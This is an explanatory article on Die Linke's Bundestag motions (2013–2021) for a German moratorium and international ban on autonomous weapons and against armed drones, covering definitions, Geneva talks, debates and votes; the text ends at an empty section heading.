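# Die Linke's Bundestag motions for a ban on autonomous weapons and armed drones

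## How Bundestag motions work, and how autonomous weapons differ from armed drones

Die Linke ("The Left") is a democratic socialist party in Germany. It has never joined a federal government and sits in opposition in the Bundestag, the national parliament, where it has tabled motions on autonomous weapons and armed drones. It wants a German moratorium on developing and buying autonomous weapons, together with an international ban on them. It also opposes armed drones for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces.

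Die Linke formed in 2007, when the successor to East Germany's ruling party merged with a western group of disaffected Social Democrats and trade unionists. It won 69 of 709 seats in the 2017 election and tabled its moratorium motion in the Bundestag's 19th term (2017 to 2021). Its parliamentary group broke up in December 2023, after Sahra Wagenknecht and her allies left to start their own party. Die Linke recovered in the 2025 election and now holds 64 of 630 seats. It opposes Bundeswehr missions abroad and arms exports, and its programme calls for replacing NATO with a collective security system that includes Russia.

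### From tabling to the vote

A motion (*Antrag*) is a proposal that the Bundestag state a position or call on the government to act. An adopted motion is not law, and a government that ignores it faces only political consequences. A parliamentary group (*Fraktion*) or five per cent of all members can table one. A group consists of members of one party, or of allied parties, who act together with full procedural rights. The Bundestag publishes each motion as a numbered printed paper (*Drucksache*), so 19/3219 is paper 3219 of the 19th term.

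The plenary can vote on a motion straight away, but more often it refers the motion to committees, with or without a first debate. One committee takes the lead and the others send it their opinions. The lead committee then votes on a recommendation (*Beschlussempfehlung*) to the plenary to accept or reject the motion. Each parliamentary group holds committee seats in proportion to its size, so a coalition with a majority in the plenary also has one in the committees, and the lead committee nearly always recommends rejecting opposition motions.

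The minutes can be misleading because, when a committee has made a recommendation, the presiding member asks who supports that recommendation rather than the motion itself. If the committee recommends rejection, a yes vote is a vote to reject the motion, so the group that wrote it votes no. If the plenary votes directly on the motion, without a recommendation, a yes vote supports it.

The minutes rarely record how many members voted each way. Members normally vote by raising their hands or standing, and the presiding member announces which groups voted for, which against and which abstained. According to the Bundestag's *Namentliche Abstimmungen* (2025), a handbook chapter on roll-call votes, officials count votes in only three cases: secret elections, roll calls, and the *Hammelsprung*, in which members file back into the chamber through separate doors. A group can demand a roll call, as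 can five per cent of the members if they are present, but not on a referral to committee. There were 245 roll calls in the whole 19th term. The minutes of a vote on an ordinary motion may therefore not show how many Social Democrats, for example, would have preferred to vote the other way.

Die Linke had no realistic prospect of winning such votes in the 19th term. The governing parties, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), held 397 seats at the end of the term against 312 for the whole opposition, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bundestag*. Their coalition agreement ruled out shifting majorities, so an SPD member who liked a Die Linke text was still expected to vote with the CDU/CSU.

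Opposition groups table such motions anyway, because a motion brings committee time and often a debate, and makes every other group take a side on the record. The practice is old. In June 1992 the Bundestag rejected the PDS/Linke Liste's bill to legalise abortion by 633 votes to 17, according to the Bundestag handbook. The group, a forerunner of Die Linke, had started the term with 17 members, according to the Bundestag's table of group sizes, *Fraktions- und Gruppenstärke* (2025). A motion is more awkward to vote down when it holds a government to its own promise, and the coalition had made one on autonomous weapons.

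### Who selects the target, and who decides to fire

An armed drone, in the sense relevant to the German motions, is an unmanned aircraft whose flight and weapons a human pilot controls remotely. A lethal autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Neither has a crew on board, but they differ in whether a human selects the target and decides to fire.

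The roboticist Noel Sharkey built a five-level scale from these two questions. Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl reproduce it in the Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment from the parliament's own research office:

1. A person selects the target and decides to attack.
2. The system suggests targets; a person chooses one and decides to attack.
3. The system selects the target, but a person must approve the attack.
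4. The system selects and attacks unless a person overrides it.
5. The system selects and attacks with no human part in either step.

The Heron TP is an Israeli drone that can carry weapons. In June 2018 the Bundestag approved five for reconnaissance, unarmed for the time being. Whether to arm them became a separate dispute. An armed Heron TP controlled by a pilot would be at level 1 or 2. In the Bundestag report, Grünwald and Kehl find that the autonomy of such drones is usually limited to flight control, navigation, reconnaissance and perhaps returning home after losing the radio link. A human operator releases the weapon by remote control.

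The Patriot, an American air-defence system that the Bundeswehr also operates, is harder to assign to a level. In automatic mode, its computer classifies incoming objects and launches interceptors at those that meet its criteria, while the crew watches and can intervene, which makes it level 4. Grünwald and Kehl describe the same arrangement in the German MANTIS, the American Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome, which are close-range defences against targets that arrive too fast for humans to react. MANTIS protects field camps from rockets and mortar shells. Once armed, it could in principle do everything itself, but the Bundeswehr's rules of engagement require an operator to control the firing. A system's level therefore depends on its rules and settings as well as its hardware.

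The third case is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target. Israel developed one, the Harpy, in the 1990s to destroy air defences. It has a wingspan of 2.1 metres and carries a 32-kilogram charge. It launches from a container on a vehicle and circles for hours, searching for radar signals of a type that its users defined beforehand. When it detects one, it dives at the source and explodes. If it finds none, it destroys itself. No one approves the attack or can call it off, which puts the Harpy at level 5 on Sharkey's scale.

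In *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Sitzung des Unterausschusses Rüstungskontrolle, Nichtverbreitung und Rüstungskontrolle*, written evidence for a Bundestag subcommittee, Dahlmann (2019) distinguishes autonomous weapons from cruise missiles. The user of a cruise missile normally fixes a particular target before launch, while the user of an autonomous weapon fixes only a class of targets and leaves the machine to pick the individual one. This answers the objection that people select the Harpy's target by choosing the search area and the type of radar. With an autonomous weapon, no person makes the legal judgement about the particular attack at the moment when it counts, such as whether it would harm civilians out of proportion. The argument seems right, and it explains why it matters so much how long a weapon searches and how large an area it covers. For example, a person who sends a Harpy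 over an empty desert for ten minutes knows fairly well what it will hit.

Some weapons can operate either autonomously or under human control. The Harop, a later relative of the Harpy, can search alone or fly under remote control with cameras. The Bundestag report lists Germany among its buyers, and in 2009 the government refused to class it as a combat drone. It called the Harop a munition whose "shooter" could watch the target and break off the attack until shortly before impact. The British Brimstone missile has one mode in which an operator holds a laser on the target and another in which the missile searches for armoured vehicles by itself. British forces fired about 24 of them in the second mode at a group of vehicles in Libya in 2011.

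### Narrow and broad definitions

In July 2018 the federal government answered written questions from the Greens about autonomous weapons. The Bundesregierung's *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), paper 19/3219, begins by limiting its answers to conceivable future weapons that would remove life-and-death decisions entirely from human control. This excludes weapons with autonomous sub-functions, such as bomb disposal, mine clearing and military protection systems. Using this definition, the government said the Bundeswehr owned no autonomous or even partly autonomous weapons, only remote-controlled ones and "automated" ones, which follow pre-programmed algorithms.

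That last distinction is weak, because the software in any weapon follows algorithms, including in the weapons the government says it wants to prevent. In *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, a study from the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) argue that the lines between "automated", "partly autonomous" and "autonomous" are already blurred, because assistance systems filter the data and prepare the choices of the people who formally decide. But the government had a practical reason to draw the line where it did. A definition that covers existing systems, such as the guns that protect military camps from mortar fire, could oblige states to give them up. Dahlmann and Dickow report that most states in the international talks, including Germany, rejected such a wide definition for this reason.

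Grünwald and Kehl found no definition of autonomous weapons that everyone accepts. They explain that states define the term according to their interests because they assume a later treaty will restrict whatever the definition covers. The working description in their Bundestag report requires a weapon to carry out missions with little or no outside human control and to respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. In 2020, they judged that no such weapon existed yet.

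The broader definitions in their report drop the second condition. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, expressly including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross looks only at the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Dahlmann adopts its definition because it depends on the human role and not on the state of technology. Grünwald and Kehl like its simplicity but consider it too broad, because it covers the Harpy and a purely functional reading of "autonomous" would also cover a simple landmine. None of these documents classifies the Patriot, so its column below shows how their wording would apply to the automatic mode described above.

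| Definition | Heron TP with a human pilot | Patriot in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German government, 2018 | No | No, a protection system | Very probably not |
| Working description in the Bundestag report, 2020 | No | No | No, its program is too rigid |
| US Defense Department, 2012 | No | Yes, as a supervised system | Yes |
| Red Cross, critical functions | No | Yes | Yes |

The Harpy's entry in the government's row is an inference. The government says it objects to machines that decide on the use of weapons against people, whereas the Harpy is an existing weapon that follows a fixed program and attacks radar stations. The Heron TP entries follow directly from the definitions in the table, none of which counts a remotely piloted drone as an autonomous weapon. An argument against arming the Heron TP therefore has to rest on grounds other than the loss of human control.

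Dahlmann and Dickow treat remote-controlled drones as forerunners of autonomous ones. A broken radio link usually ends a remote-controlled mission, and sensors produce more data than an operator can read. Both problems give armed forces a reason to automate more of the work. Dahlmann and Dickow also note that parliamentary debate up to 2018 had concentrated almost entirely on armed drones.

### The Geneva talks and the promise of *Ächtung*

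States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, with Germany chairing the last two meetings, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result. It has produced one preventive ban, which prohibits the use of blinding lasers. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on consensus and concluded their own treaties outside the CCW.

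By the end of 2018, 28 states favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Dahlmann and Dickow. The United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea were against. The division largely followed whether a state had the means and the wish to build such weapons. In November 2017, Germany and France had proposed a compromise that began with a political declaration in favour of human control, followed by transparency measures and later a military code of conduct. Germany saw the declaration as a first step, while France showed no interest in a binding treaty to follow it. Dahlmann and Dickow also mention national moratoria as a weaker option until an international rule exists.

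In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, which the states adopted that November. Under these principles, for example, humanitarian law applies to these weapons and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The phrase "human control" is missing from them, which Dahlmann attributes largely to American efforts.

In their 2013 coalition agreement, Germany's CDU/CSU and SPD promised to work for an *Ächtung* (proscription) under international law of fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. They renewed the pledge in 2018, using the more common term "autonomous weapon systems".

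*Ächtung* translates as "outlawing" or "proscribing", and German politicians use it both for a binding prohibition and for a collective condemnation without legal force. The Bundestag report uses it in both senses. It calls anti-personnel mines *geächtet* because a treaty bans them, but elsewhere it describes some states as demanding "an *Ächtung* and an effective ban", which suggests that an *Ächtung* alone would not be an effective ban. The words "under international law" in the 2013 pledge suggest a treaty. According to Dahlmann and Dickow, Foreign Minister Heiko Maas also read the pledge that way, but only as a long-term goal, to be pursued after a political declaration.

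The Bundesregierung took the same position in its answer to the Greens. It said that *Ächtung* remained the aim but was not achievable for now because of the positions of the CCW states. The Greens had also asked whether Germany would outlaw the weapons nationally in the meantime. The government replied that international humanitarian law and arms control agreements already bound it, and that it planned no further legislation.

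## The motions for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, 2019 to 2021

Die Linke called for an international ban on autonomous weapons before it called for a German moratorium. In the last summer of the 18th term, Gehrcke, Neu and colleagues (2017) put twelve disarmament demands to the Bundestag in *Abrüstung jetzt und hier beginnen* (paper 18/12799). The tenth was for an initiative for a binding ban on armed drones, autonomous weapon systems and nuclear-capable cruise missiles. The paper also called for Germany to cancel the purchase of the Heron TP drone at once, but it did not call for a national halt to autonomous weapons and mentioned them only in the tenth demand.

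Die Linke proposed the moratorium in the first half of 2019 in paper 19/9342, whose lead signatories were Matthias Höhn, Heike Hänsel and Sevim Dağdelen. Its title translates as "Declare a German moratorium on autonomous weapon systems and initiate a ban under international law". The defence committee recommended rejection in paper 19/14498, and the plenary voted on 31 January 2020. The minutes of that sitting, the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), give the motion's title but not its text, so its demands appear there only in the title and in Kathrin Vogler's speech for the group.

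Vogler wanted the government to declare a unilateral moratorium on developing and buying the weapons. She also wanted it to work internationally for a ban, as the coalition agreement promised. Her third demand was that the government ensure in the EU that the European Parliament's resolution against autonomous weapons took effect and that the European Defence Fund, a new budget for joint arms projects, did not undermine the resolution. The first two demands match the title, while the third is closer to a Greens motion that the plenary debated at the same time.

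### The Greens' two motions

The Greens had tabled a very similar text, *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag* (Keul, Brugger and colleagues, 2019), on 5 June 2019 as paper 19/10637. It takes the moratorium from a 2013 proposal by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

| Demand | Die Linke (title and Vogler's speech) | Greens (19/10637) |
|---|---|---|
| German moratorium on development and purchase | Yes, unilateral | Yes, until an international instrument exists |
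| Binding international ban | Yes | Yes, by treaty negotiations within the CCW |
| Moratoria in other EU states | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Common EU line | Carry out the European Parliament's resolution | A Council position for a comprehensive ban |
| European Defence Fund | No funding that undercuts the resolution | No demand here; a separate motion covers it |

The Greens argue mainly against delay. The more countries invest in military AI, they say, the harder it becomes to reverse the automation, and some states are using the slow Geneva talks to catch up technically. They add that manufacturers can build autonomous weapons cheaply and in large numbers without any AI, so the weapons could spread widely. They also list supporters from outside the peace movement, including the BDI, the federation of German industry, which also represents arms makers. Their best example of pressure working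 without a treaty is KAIST, a South Korean research institute that gave up a planned programme on lethal autonomous weapons after foreign scientists threatened a boycott. The example is encouraging but limited, because a university institute depends on the goodwill of foreign colleagues much more than a defence ministry does.

Their sharpest passage concerns the Franco-German proposal for a political declaration, which Keul and colleagues say contradicts the German government's own public statements.

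The separate motion on the Defence Fund, paper 19/5895, was older. The European Commission wanted to give the fund 13 billion euros up to 2027. For a smaller forerunner programme, the European Parliament had wanted to bar funding for a list of weapons, including fully autonomous ones, but the final compromise only obliged the programme to respect international law. The Commission's draft for the new fund kept that compromise. In *Keine Förderung Letaler Autonomer Waffensysteme durch den Europäischen Verteidigungsfonds*, Keul, Bause and colleagues (2018) objected that the EU has to respect international law anyway, and that this law does not yet regulate autonomous weapons. They wanted the German government to press for the Parliament's list.

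By June 2019 the negotiators had done much of this. According to the Greens' treaty motion, they had explicitly excluded lethal autonomous weapons from the fund. The plenary voted on the fund motion more than seven months later, when the motion's main aim was already EU policy by the Greens' own account. When Vogler raised the fund in the debate, the SPD member Eberhard Brecht called out "Reading helps!" without specifying what he was referring to.

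### The objection that nobody had defined the weapons

The three motions came up together as the last item on a Friday, with half an hour set aside for debate. A fourth motion, on explosive weapons in populated areas, was debated in the same slot and went to committee. Speakers from every group said that machines should not decide whom to kill, and Jan Nolte of the right-wing AfD clearly rejected "killer robots" acting independently. The speakers disagreed about what Germany should do about such weapons.

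Gisela Manderla of the CDU/CSU said that no definition of autonomous weapons existed, so a demand to deny them funding had nothing to apply to. She wanted states to agree on a definition first, for instance within the CCW. Nolte also objected to the lack of a definition. He said that assistance systems in a tank already collect, sort and filter data, and so steer the crew's decisions, and he asked whether a moratorium would cover them. He also wanted to keep autonomous missile defence, and Marcus Faber of the liberal FDP did not want to ban the Patriot air defence system.

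The objection has some merit, because what Germany would have given up under a moratorium depends on which weapons it covered. The Bundeswehr owned no weapons that met the government's narrow definition, so a moratorium based on it would have changed almost nothing, whereas one based on the Red Cross definition could have stopped the next order for Patriot batteries.

Manderla's version fails against the Greens' texts, however. The fund motion would exclude "fully autonomous weapons" that make attacks without human control possible, and its reasoning describes them as weapons too autonomous for a human to intervene in choosing and destroying targets. The treaty motion refers to weapons that find and attack targets "without a human still being able to intervene". This wording is rough, but it is enough to classify the familiar cases. The Patriot would stay legal because its crew can stop it,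 and so would Nolte's tank, because the crew still fires. The Harpy would be banned because nobody can call it off after launch. The wording doesn't specify how much of a chance to intervene is enough. For example, a crew with two seconds to veto an interception would formally be able to intervene but could hardly do so in practice.

Diplomats had already begun to work around the missing definition. The antimilitarist research group IMI (2019) cites a count by the Swedish peace institute SIPRI of 381 systems with autonomous functions, and says the discussion had turned to human control instead. In her written evidence to the Bundestag's disarmament subcommittee, Dahlmann explains that such control requires a person who understands the situation and can intervene in selecting and attacking the target. Designers must build both into the weapon and users must respect them, though the degree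 of control may vary with the circumstances. A treaty could require this of all weapons without listing the forbidden ones. Katja Keul, who opened the debate for the Greens, took the same approach when she said the talks concerned functions in many different weapons rather than a single type, such as landmines.

Faber said that neither the selection of targets nor the attack on them should be autonomous, but his position did not account for the Patriot, which does both in automatic mode. Christian Schmidt of the CDU/CSU drew a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons that could resolve this. He said that when an algorithm decides in an offensive weapon, that is "no decision" and is inhumane.

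Schmidt was also correcting a remark that Faber had aimed at Die Linke. Faber had said that the spring guns on East Germany's border were among the first German weapons with autonomous functions, and had asked Vogler what she thought of the part her party's predecessor had played in them. Hänsel called this a diversion. The question was a fair one to put to the party, but it was not an argument against the motion. A spring gun shoots whoever sets it off, without anyone deciding to fire, which makes it a very good example of what the motion was meant to prevent.

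### A treaty without the military powers

Karl-Heinz Brunner, the SPD's spokesman on disarmament, called the idea of a machine passing a death sentence on a human being "perverse". He said the world had to outlaw autonomous weapons before anyone used them, but he thought the motions would not achieve that. He argued that a ban treaty would attract the states that never wanted such weapons, while those that had or wanted them would stay out and do as they liked. He said Germany should build on the 2019 consensus on eleven guiding principles and keep its reputation as a mediator, and that rushing ahead without its allies would be "German first".

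When Brunner said that the other states would do what they wanted, Hänsel called out from her seat that they were already doing so. When he spoke of first building a consensus that rules must apply at all, she asked whether that would take another ten years.

Brunner's argument applies better to the campaign's plans than to the Greens' motion. Keul visited the Geneva talks in August and reported in *Reisebericht Genf* (2019) that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a fresh start outside the UN framework, with whichever states were willing. The German government saw no point in this without the United States, Russia or China. The Greens' motion asks for negotiations within the CCW, which includes all three. The title of Die Linke's motion does not name a forum.

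Still, the difference may not last long in practice. Vogler herself said that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States were blocking every step towards restrictions, and Küchenmeister (2019), in *Autonome Waffen*, adds Britain. A government that followed the Greens' motion would probably have met a veto in Geneva. It would then have had to choose between giving up and seeking a treaty outside the Geneva talks, and Brunner's objection would apply. His alternative has the same weakness, because the states that can block a treaty can also block any binding rule developed from the guiding principles.

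The charge of "German first" is weaker against the moratorium, because a halt in Germany would leave allies free to build their own autonomous weapons. It would affect them only where they develop a weapon jointly with Germany, and nobody in the debate mentioned such a project.

### Research and the expert hearing

Faber and the CDU/CSU's Nikolas Löbel argued most directly against a moratorium. Faber said that a ban on development would stop Germany from producing its own results, and that Germany had to be able to take part in the discussion to steer it. Löbel agreed that humans must decide about life and death, but said that a country has to do research to know what is possible and where to draw the line. He thought a national ban might make Germans feel morally superior while reducing their influence abroad. Nolte added that other countries would not renounce these weapons, so German soldiers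 had to learn how to fight them.

When Löbel complained about banning research, the Green member Agnieszka Brugger called out that nobody wanted to do that. This is true of the treaty motion, which would halt only development and purchase. But Löbel's worry had some basis in the Greens' fund motion, which states that outlawing a weapon always covers research as well and calls on the EU not to support research that would make the international process harder.

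The claim that Germany would lose its influence in the Geneva talks under a moratorium is weaker. The 28 states that wanted a ban took part in the talks alongside the states that were building the weapons. Germany itself had chaired two of the meetings while insisting that it owned no autonomous weapons, though a country with no programme may know less about the technology, and others may take it less seriously.

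Faber said that the experts at the subcommittee's hearing on 6 November 2019 had unanimously backed his view. In written evidence to the hearing, the physicist Jürgen Altmann warned that autonomous weapons would bring such large advantages in combat, mainly through faster decisions, that armed forces would race to acquire them. He also feared that they would make surprise attacks possible, even strikes meant to disarm an opponent. These warnings are a reason for restraint. Neither they nor Dahlmann's evidence on human control supports the idea that Germany should develop the weapons in order to be heard. Löbel also cited the hearing, but concluded from it that no uniform definition existed.

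Faber may have meant only that the experts wanted Germany to take part in the discussion. They could easily have agreed on that, as his opponents did. When he said that Germany must join in, Keul called out "Of course!" The written evidence of Altmann and Dahlmann does not support the much stronger claim that the experts unanimously opposed a moratorium.

### Three votes and the SPD's ban

The plenary rejected all three motions, as the committees had recommended. The votes were on the committees' recommendations, so the table shows a vote for a recommendation as a position against the motion.

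| Motion | Die Linke | Greens | SPD | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke: German moratorium and ban (19/9342) | For | Abstained | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Greens: UN ban treaty and moratorium (19/10637) | For | For | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Greens: no money from the Defence Fund (19/5895) | For | For | Against | Against | Abstained | For |

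The AfD supported the fund motion because it opposed the whole fund, not because it wanted a ban. Nolte explained that his group saw the fund as a step towards a European army and a European superstate, and so would vote against any spending from it. Faber gave no reason for the FDP's abstention.

The Greens' abstention on Die Linke's motion is harder to explain. Vogler had just said how glad she was to demand a moratorium together with the Greens, and members of both groups applauded. Minutes later, Die Linke voted for the Greens' treaty motion. The Bundestag minutes give no reason for the abstention, and Keul's speech does not mention Die Linke's motion. The Greens can hardly have objected to a moratorium itself, since their own motion contained one.

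The SPD's vote is the hardest to reconcile with what the party had said. On 8 February 2019, *Keine Automatisierung der Kriegsführung* (Hitschler, Brunner and Weber 2019) announced a position paper in which the SPD group called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons under international law. The three wrote that they "categorically" rejected developing, buying or using such weapons. *Autonome Waffensysteme international ächten*, an undated statement by Brunner and Hitschler at the close of a Geneva conference, went further and called for the clear international goal of negotiating a binding ban treaty.

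The SPD could say that it shared the goal of a treaty and disagreed only about how to reach it. Brunner said roughly that, although his remark about the blind making a treaty against the sighted is hard to reconcile with his own call for one. The SPD's opposition to a national moratorium is harder to reconcile with its position, because the party already categorically rejected developing and buying these weapons, which is what a moratorium would stop. In his speech, Brunner's only argument against it was the general charge of going it alone. The SPD more likely opposed it because the coalition parties had promised not to vote separately, which would also explain why the party's position paper had so little effect on its votes.

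### The Future Combat Air System

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a joint plan by Germany, France and Spain for a new fighter aircraft that would fly in a network with drones. In *Projekt Luftkampfsystem FCAS stoppen* (paper 19/30935), dated 22 June 2021, Pflüger, Neu and colleagues (2021) asked the Bundestag to end German participation. They called instead for a unilateral moratorium on developing and buying autonomous weapons until UN negotiations on a ban had succeeded.

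The timing was due to a spending decision the next day, when the budget and defence committees were to vote on an agreement that would commit Germany to more than 4.5 billion euros. Die Linke's 2017 motion had put the whole defence budget for that year at 37 billion. Pflüger and colleagues said later commitments could reach hundreds of billions and complained that nobody had estimated the total cost. They wanted the full Bundestag, not just two committees, to decide on a sum of this size.

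They also argued that humans would no longer make some of the decisions to use weapons in the planned system, and that designing it would defeat the purpose of the Geneva talks in which Germany was taking part. They did not specify which decisions or give a source. The motion calls FCAS "partly autonomous", but the government's pledge covered only weapons entirely outside human control, so the government could have gone on building FCAS and still claimed to keep its promise. Die Linke avoided this problem by demanding an end to FCAS as well as a moratorium, because the demand to end FCAS did not depend on how autonomous weapons were defined.

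The motion also set a demanding condition for ending the moratorium, which was that the UN talks had to succeed. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single opponent of a ban could prevent that, and the German moratorium would then continue for as long as the United States or Russia held out. This was no drawback for Die Linke, which did not want Germany to have the weapons at all, but it gave anyone who saw the moratorium as a temporary step a good reason to hesitate.

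The group tabled the paper three months before the federal election of September 2021. Any motion the Bundestag has not dealt with by the end of its term lapses, and the next Bundestag takes it up only if someone tables it again.

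## The motions against armed drones, 2013 to 2021

Die Linke's motions against armed drones began six years before its moratorium motion on autonomous weapons. Since a human controls these drones, the party had to argue from the way states use them. Besides the disarmament motion of 2017, it tabled these five papers:

| Paper | Date | Main demand | Link to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17/12437 | February 2013 | No armed drones for the Bundeswehr, and a convention outlawing them | None in the committee's summary |
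| 17/13898 | 11 June 2013 | The same, plus withdrawal from a NATO surveillance drone project | Mentions "automated" weapons in passing |
| 19/1831 | 24 April 2018 | No armed or armable drones | One binding *Ächtung* for remote-controlled and autonomous weapons |
| 19/22369 | 8 September 2020 | No armed drones, and no munitions for existing ones | None |
| 19/26871 | 23 February 2021 | No money for an armable Eurodrone | Treats armed drones as a step towards autonomy |

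The first motion also called for a German ban on research, development, production and trade. The plenary debated it on 28 February 2013 and sent it to the defence committee, which recommended rejection on 13 March. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses* (Beck, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) records that the CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP voted for rejection, Die Linke voted against rejection and the Greens abstained. The CDU/CSU said that the Bundeswehr needed armed drones, but that the motion was superfluous because no purchase was imminent. The Greens agreed with Die Linke that the legal and moral questions needed more debate, but disliked the motion's narrow focus on national defence. The SPD said only that it rejected the motion. It was in opposition at the time, so it cannot have been acting out of loyalty to a coalition partner.

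The June paper was a resolution motion (*Entschließungsantrag*), which attaches a political statement to another item of business, in this case the government's answer to SPD questions about combat drones. By then the government had asked the United States whether it could buy the Reaper, an armed American drone, and had spent over 500 million euros on the Euro Hawk, a failed surveillance drone. In *Haltung der Bundesregierung zum Erwerb und Einsatz von Kampfdrohnen*, Schäfer, Gehrcke and colleagues (2013) therefore opposed surveillance drones as well. They also wanted the government to prevent unlawful drone operations that used American or NATO facilities in Germany. The wider scope made the motion harder to support, because a member who objected only to armed drones would also have had to vote against a NATO reconnaissance project.

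In *Keine Beschaffung von bewaffneten Drohnen* (Hänsel, Hunko and colleagues, 2018), the group called on Germany to give up even drones that could be armed later, and to press the other EU states to do the same. Two months later the Bundestag approved the lease of the Heron TP, a drone that can be armed later.

The 2020 motion was much narrower. Under the 2018 coalition agreement, the Bundestag was to decide separately on weapons for the Heron TP after a detailed legal and ethical assessment. In *Keine Ausrüstung der Bundeswehr mit bewaffneten Drohnen*, Neu, Pflüger and colleagues (2020) proposed in a single sentence that the Bundestag decide against them. They left out the international ban, the American bases and autonomous weapons, so a member could support the motion without accepting the rest of Die Linke's foreign policy.

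The last of the five papers opposed the Eurodrone, a joint project with France, Italy and Spain. In *Keine Beteiligung an der Entwicklung einer bewaffnungsfähigen Eurodrohne*, Pflüger, Hänsel and colleagues (2021) objected that the defence ministry wanted to commit Germany to at least 21 aircraft, for delivery from 2028.

The Bundestag prints motions before voting on them, so the papers of June 2013, April 2018 and February 2021 do not show how the parliamentary groups voted. None of the three stopped the project it opposed. The 2020 motion reached the plenary that December, in the same week the SPD blocked the arming of the Heron TP.

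### The case against armed drones and the replies

Die Linke based its case mainly on the American record with armed drones. Schäfer and colleagues wrote that most studies put the number of civilians killed by drones in Pakistan alone at several hundred, and that the victims of "targeted killings" were often mere suspects. *Stoppt den Drohnenkrieg!*, a brochure the parliamentary group published in October 2020, cited estimates of up to 2,200 civilian deaths worldwide.

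Supporters replied that the Bundeswehr would use the weapon differently. Henning Otte of the CDU/CSU told the plenary that drones were merely remote-controlled aircraft flown by trained German soldiers, according to the Bundestag minutes of 17 December 2020. The defence ministry noted in its report on the public debate it held about drones (BMVg, 2020) that German forces need the Bundestag's consent before any armed deployment, with or without drones.

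Christian Marxsen of the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg submitted written evidence, *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung*, to a Bundestag hearing in October 2020. He found no general ban on buying or using armed drones in either international or German constitutional law. Armed forces can use them lawfully if they distinguish fighters from civilians and keep the harm proportionate. He also rejected the opposite claim, that the state's duty to protect its soldiers obliges it to arm drones, because the duty leaves the government wide discretion over the means and a missile is not passive protection like armour.

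The American killings therefore show how a government can use armed drones, but not how Germany would use them. Die Linke answered that assurances bind only the government that gives them. Its brochure adds that at a press conference in July 2020 the ministry avoided explicitly ruling out targeted killings. A later majority could loosen the rules for drones, though it could do the same for fighter jets. Drones differ from jets in their endurance. The Heron TP can circle for over 30 hours, long enough to follow a suspect and wait for an opportunity to strike.

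Endurance was also the supporters' best argument, because an armed drone could already be overhead when a threat appeared, while fighter jets could help but had to fly in first. Otte recalled soldiers in Kunduz, in Afghanistan, who saw a threat through an unarmed drone and could only lie down and hope. André Wüstner, the head of the armed forces association, told the October hearing that drone crews were "condemned to be observers", as reported in DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020).

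Pflüger and colleagues countered that hostile action had killed no German soldier since 2014. That affects how urgent the purchase was, but has little bearing on whether an armed drone would help in an ambush. The researcher Anja Dahlmann gave DW a more useful assessment. She thought that armed drones could help against insurgents on foreign missions, but that five aircraft, perhaps divided among several missions, were too few to make much difference. In national defence, an enemy would quickly shoot down such slow machines.

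Pflüger and colleagues made a similar prediction and argued that if air defences make piloted drones useless against other states, governments will use them mainly against non-state groups, which is where the unlawful killings have happened.

Marxsen's evidence supports Die Linke on the threshold for using force. He considered it very plausible that governments would agree to missions more readily if they expected fewer casualties of their own. He added that allies would ask for German drones, and that German governments had given in to allies before despite legal doubts. His examples are the American use of bases in Germany during the 2003 Iraq war and the Bundeswehr's Syria mission from 2015, which he considers unlawful, although other lawyers disagree.

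Bundeswehr representatives claimed instead that strict rules of engagement would raise the threshold. Such rules limit what a pilot may do once a mission has begun, but Marxsen was mainly concerned with the decision to begin it. He argued that the Bundestag's consent is a weaker check on that decision than it seems, because the majority that votes on a mission also supports the government that proposes it. The Constitutional Court does not generally review whether missions are lawful, and victims cannot claim state liability in German courts. These gaps exist for every weapon the Bundeswehr uses abroad, so they support the case for stronger court oversight as much as the case for fewer drones.

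The proliferation argument is stronger against the Eurodrone than against the Heron TP. About 40 states already had armed drones by 2021, according to a report by an SPD working group (SPD, 2021), and Germany could hardly have changed that by leaving five leased Heron TPs unarmed. The Eurodrone, however, was a new weapon for four European countries under an EU programme that the German defence ministry led, so a German withdrawal would have had real consequences.

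Die Linke's last argument was that armed drones would lead to autonomous weapons. Pflüger and colleagues conceded that a human still decides when to fire, but expected algorithms to take over gradually. They said the Eurodrone was meant to accompany the planned FCAS fighter in a swarm and repel attacks without human involvement. In the brochure, Die Linke called armed drones a "door-opener" for autonomous swarms and claimed that the only effective way to prevent autonomous warfare was to keep drones unarmed.

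The first claim is plausible, and the Greens and some Social Democrats shared the worry. The second goes too far. The Harpy already attacks on its own, and it was not developed by arming a piloted drone. A state can also arm its drones and still prohibit autonomous attacks, as the SPD later proposed. Even the brochure lists the two bans as separate demands, which fits the facts better than the single *Ächtung* in the 2018 motion.

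### What the FDP, the Greens and the AfD wanted

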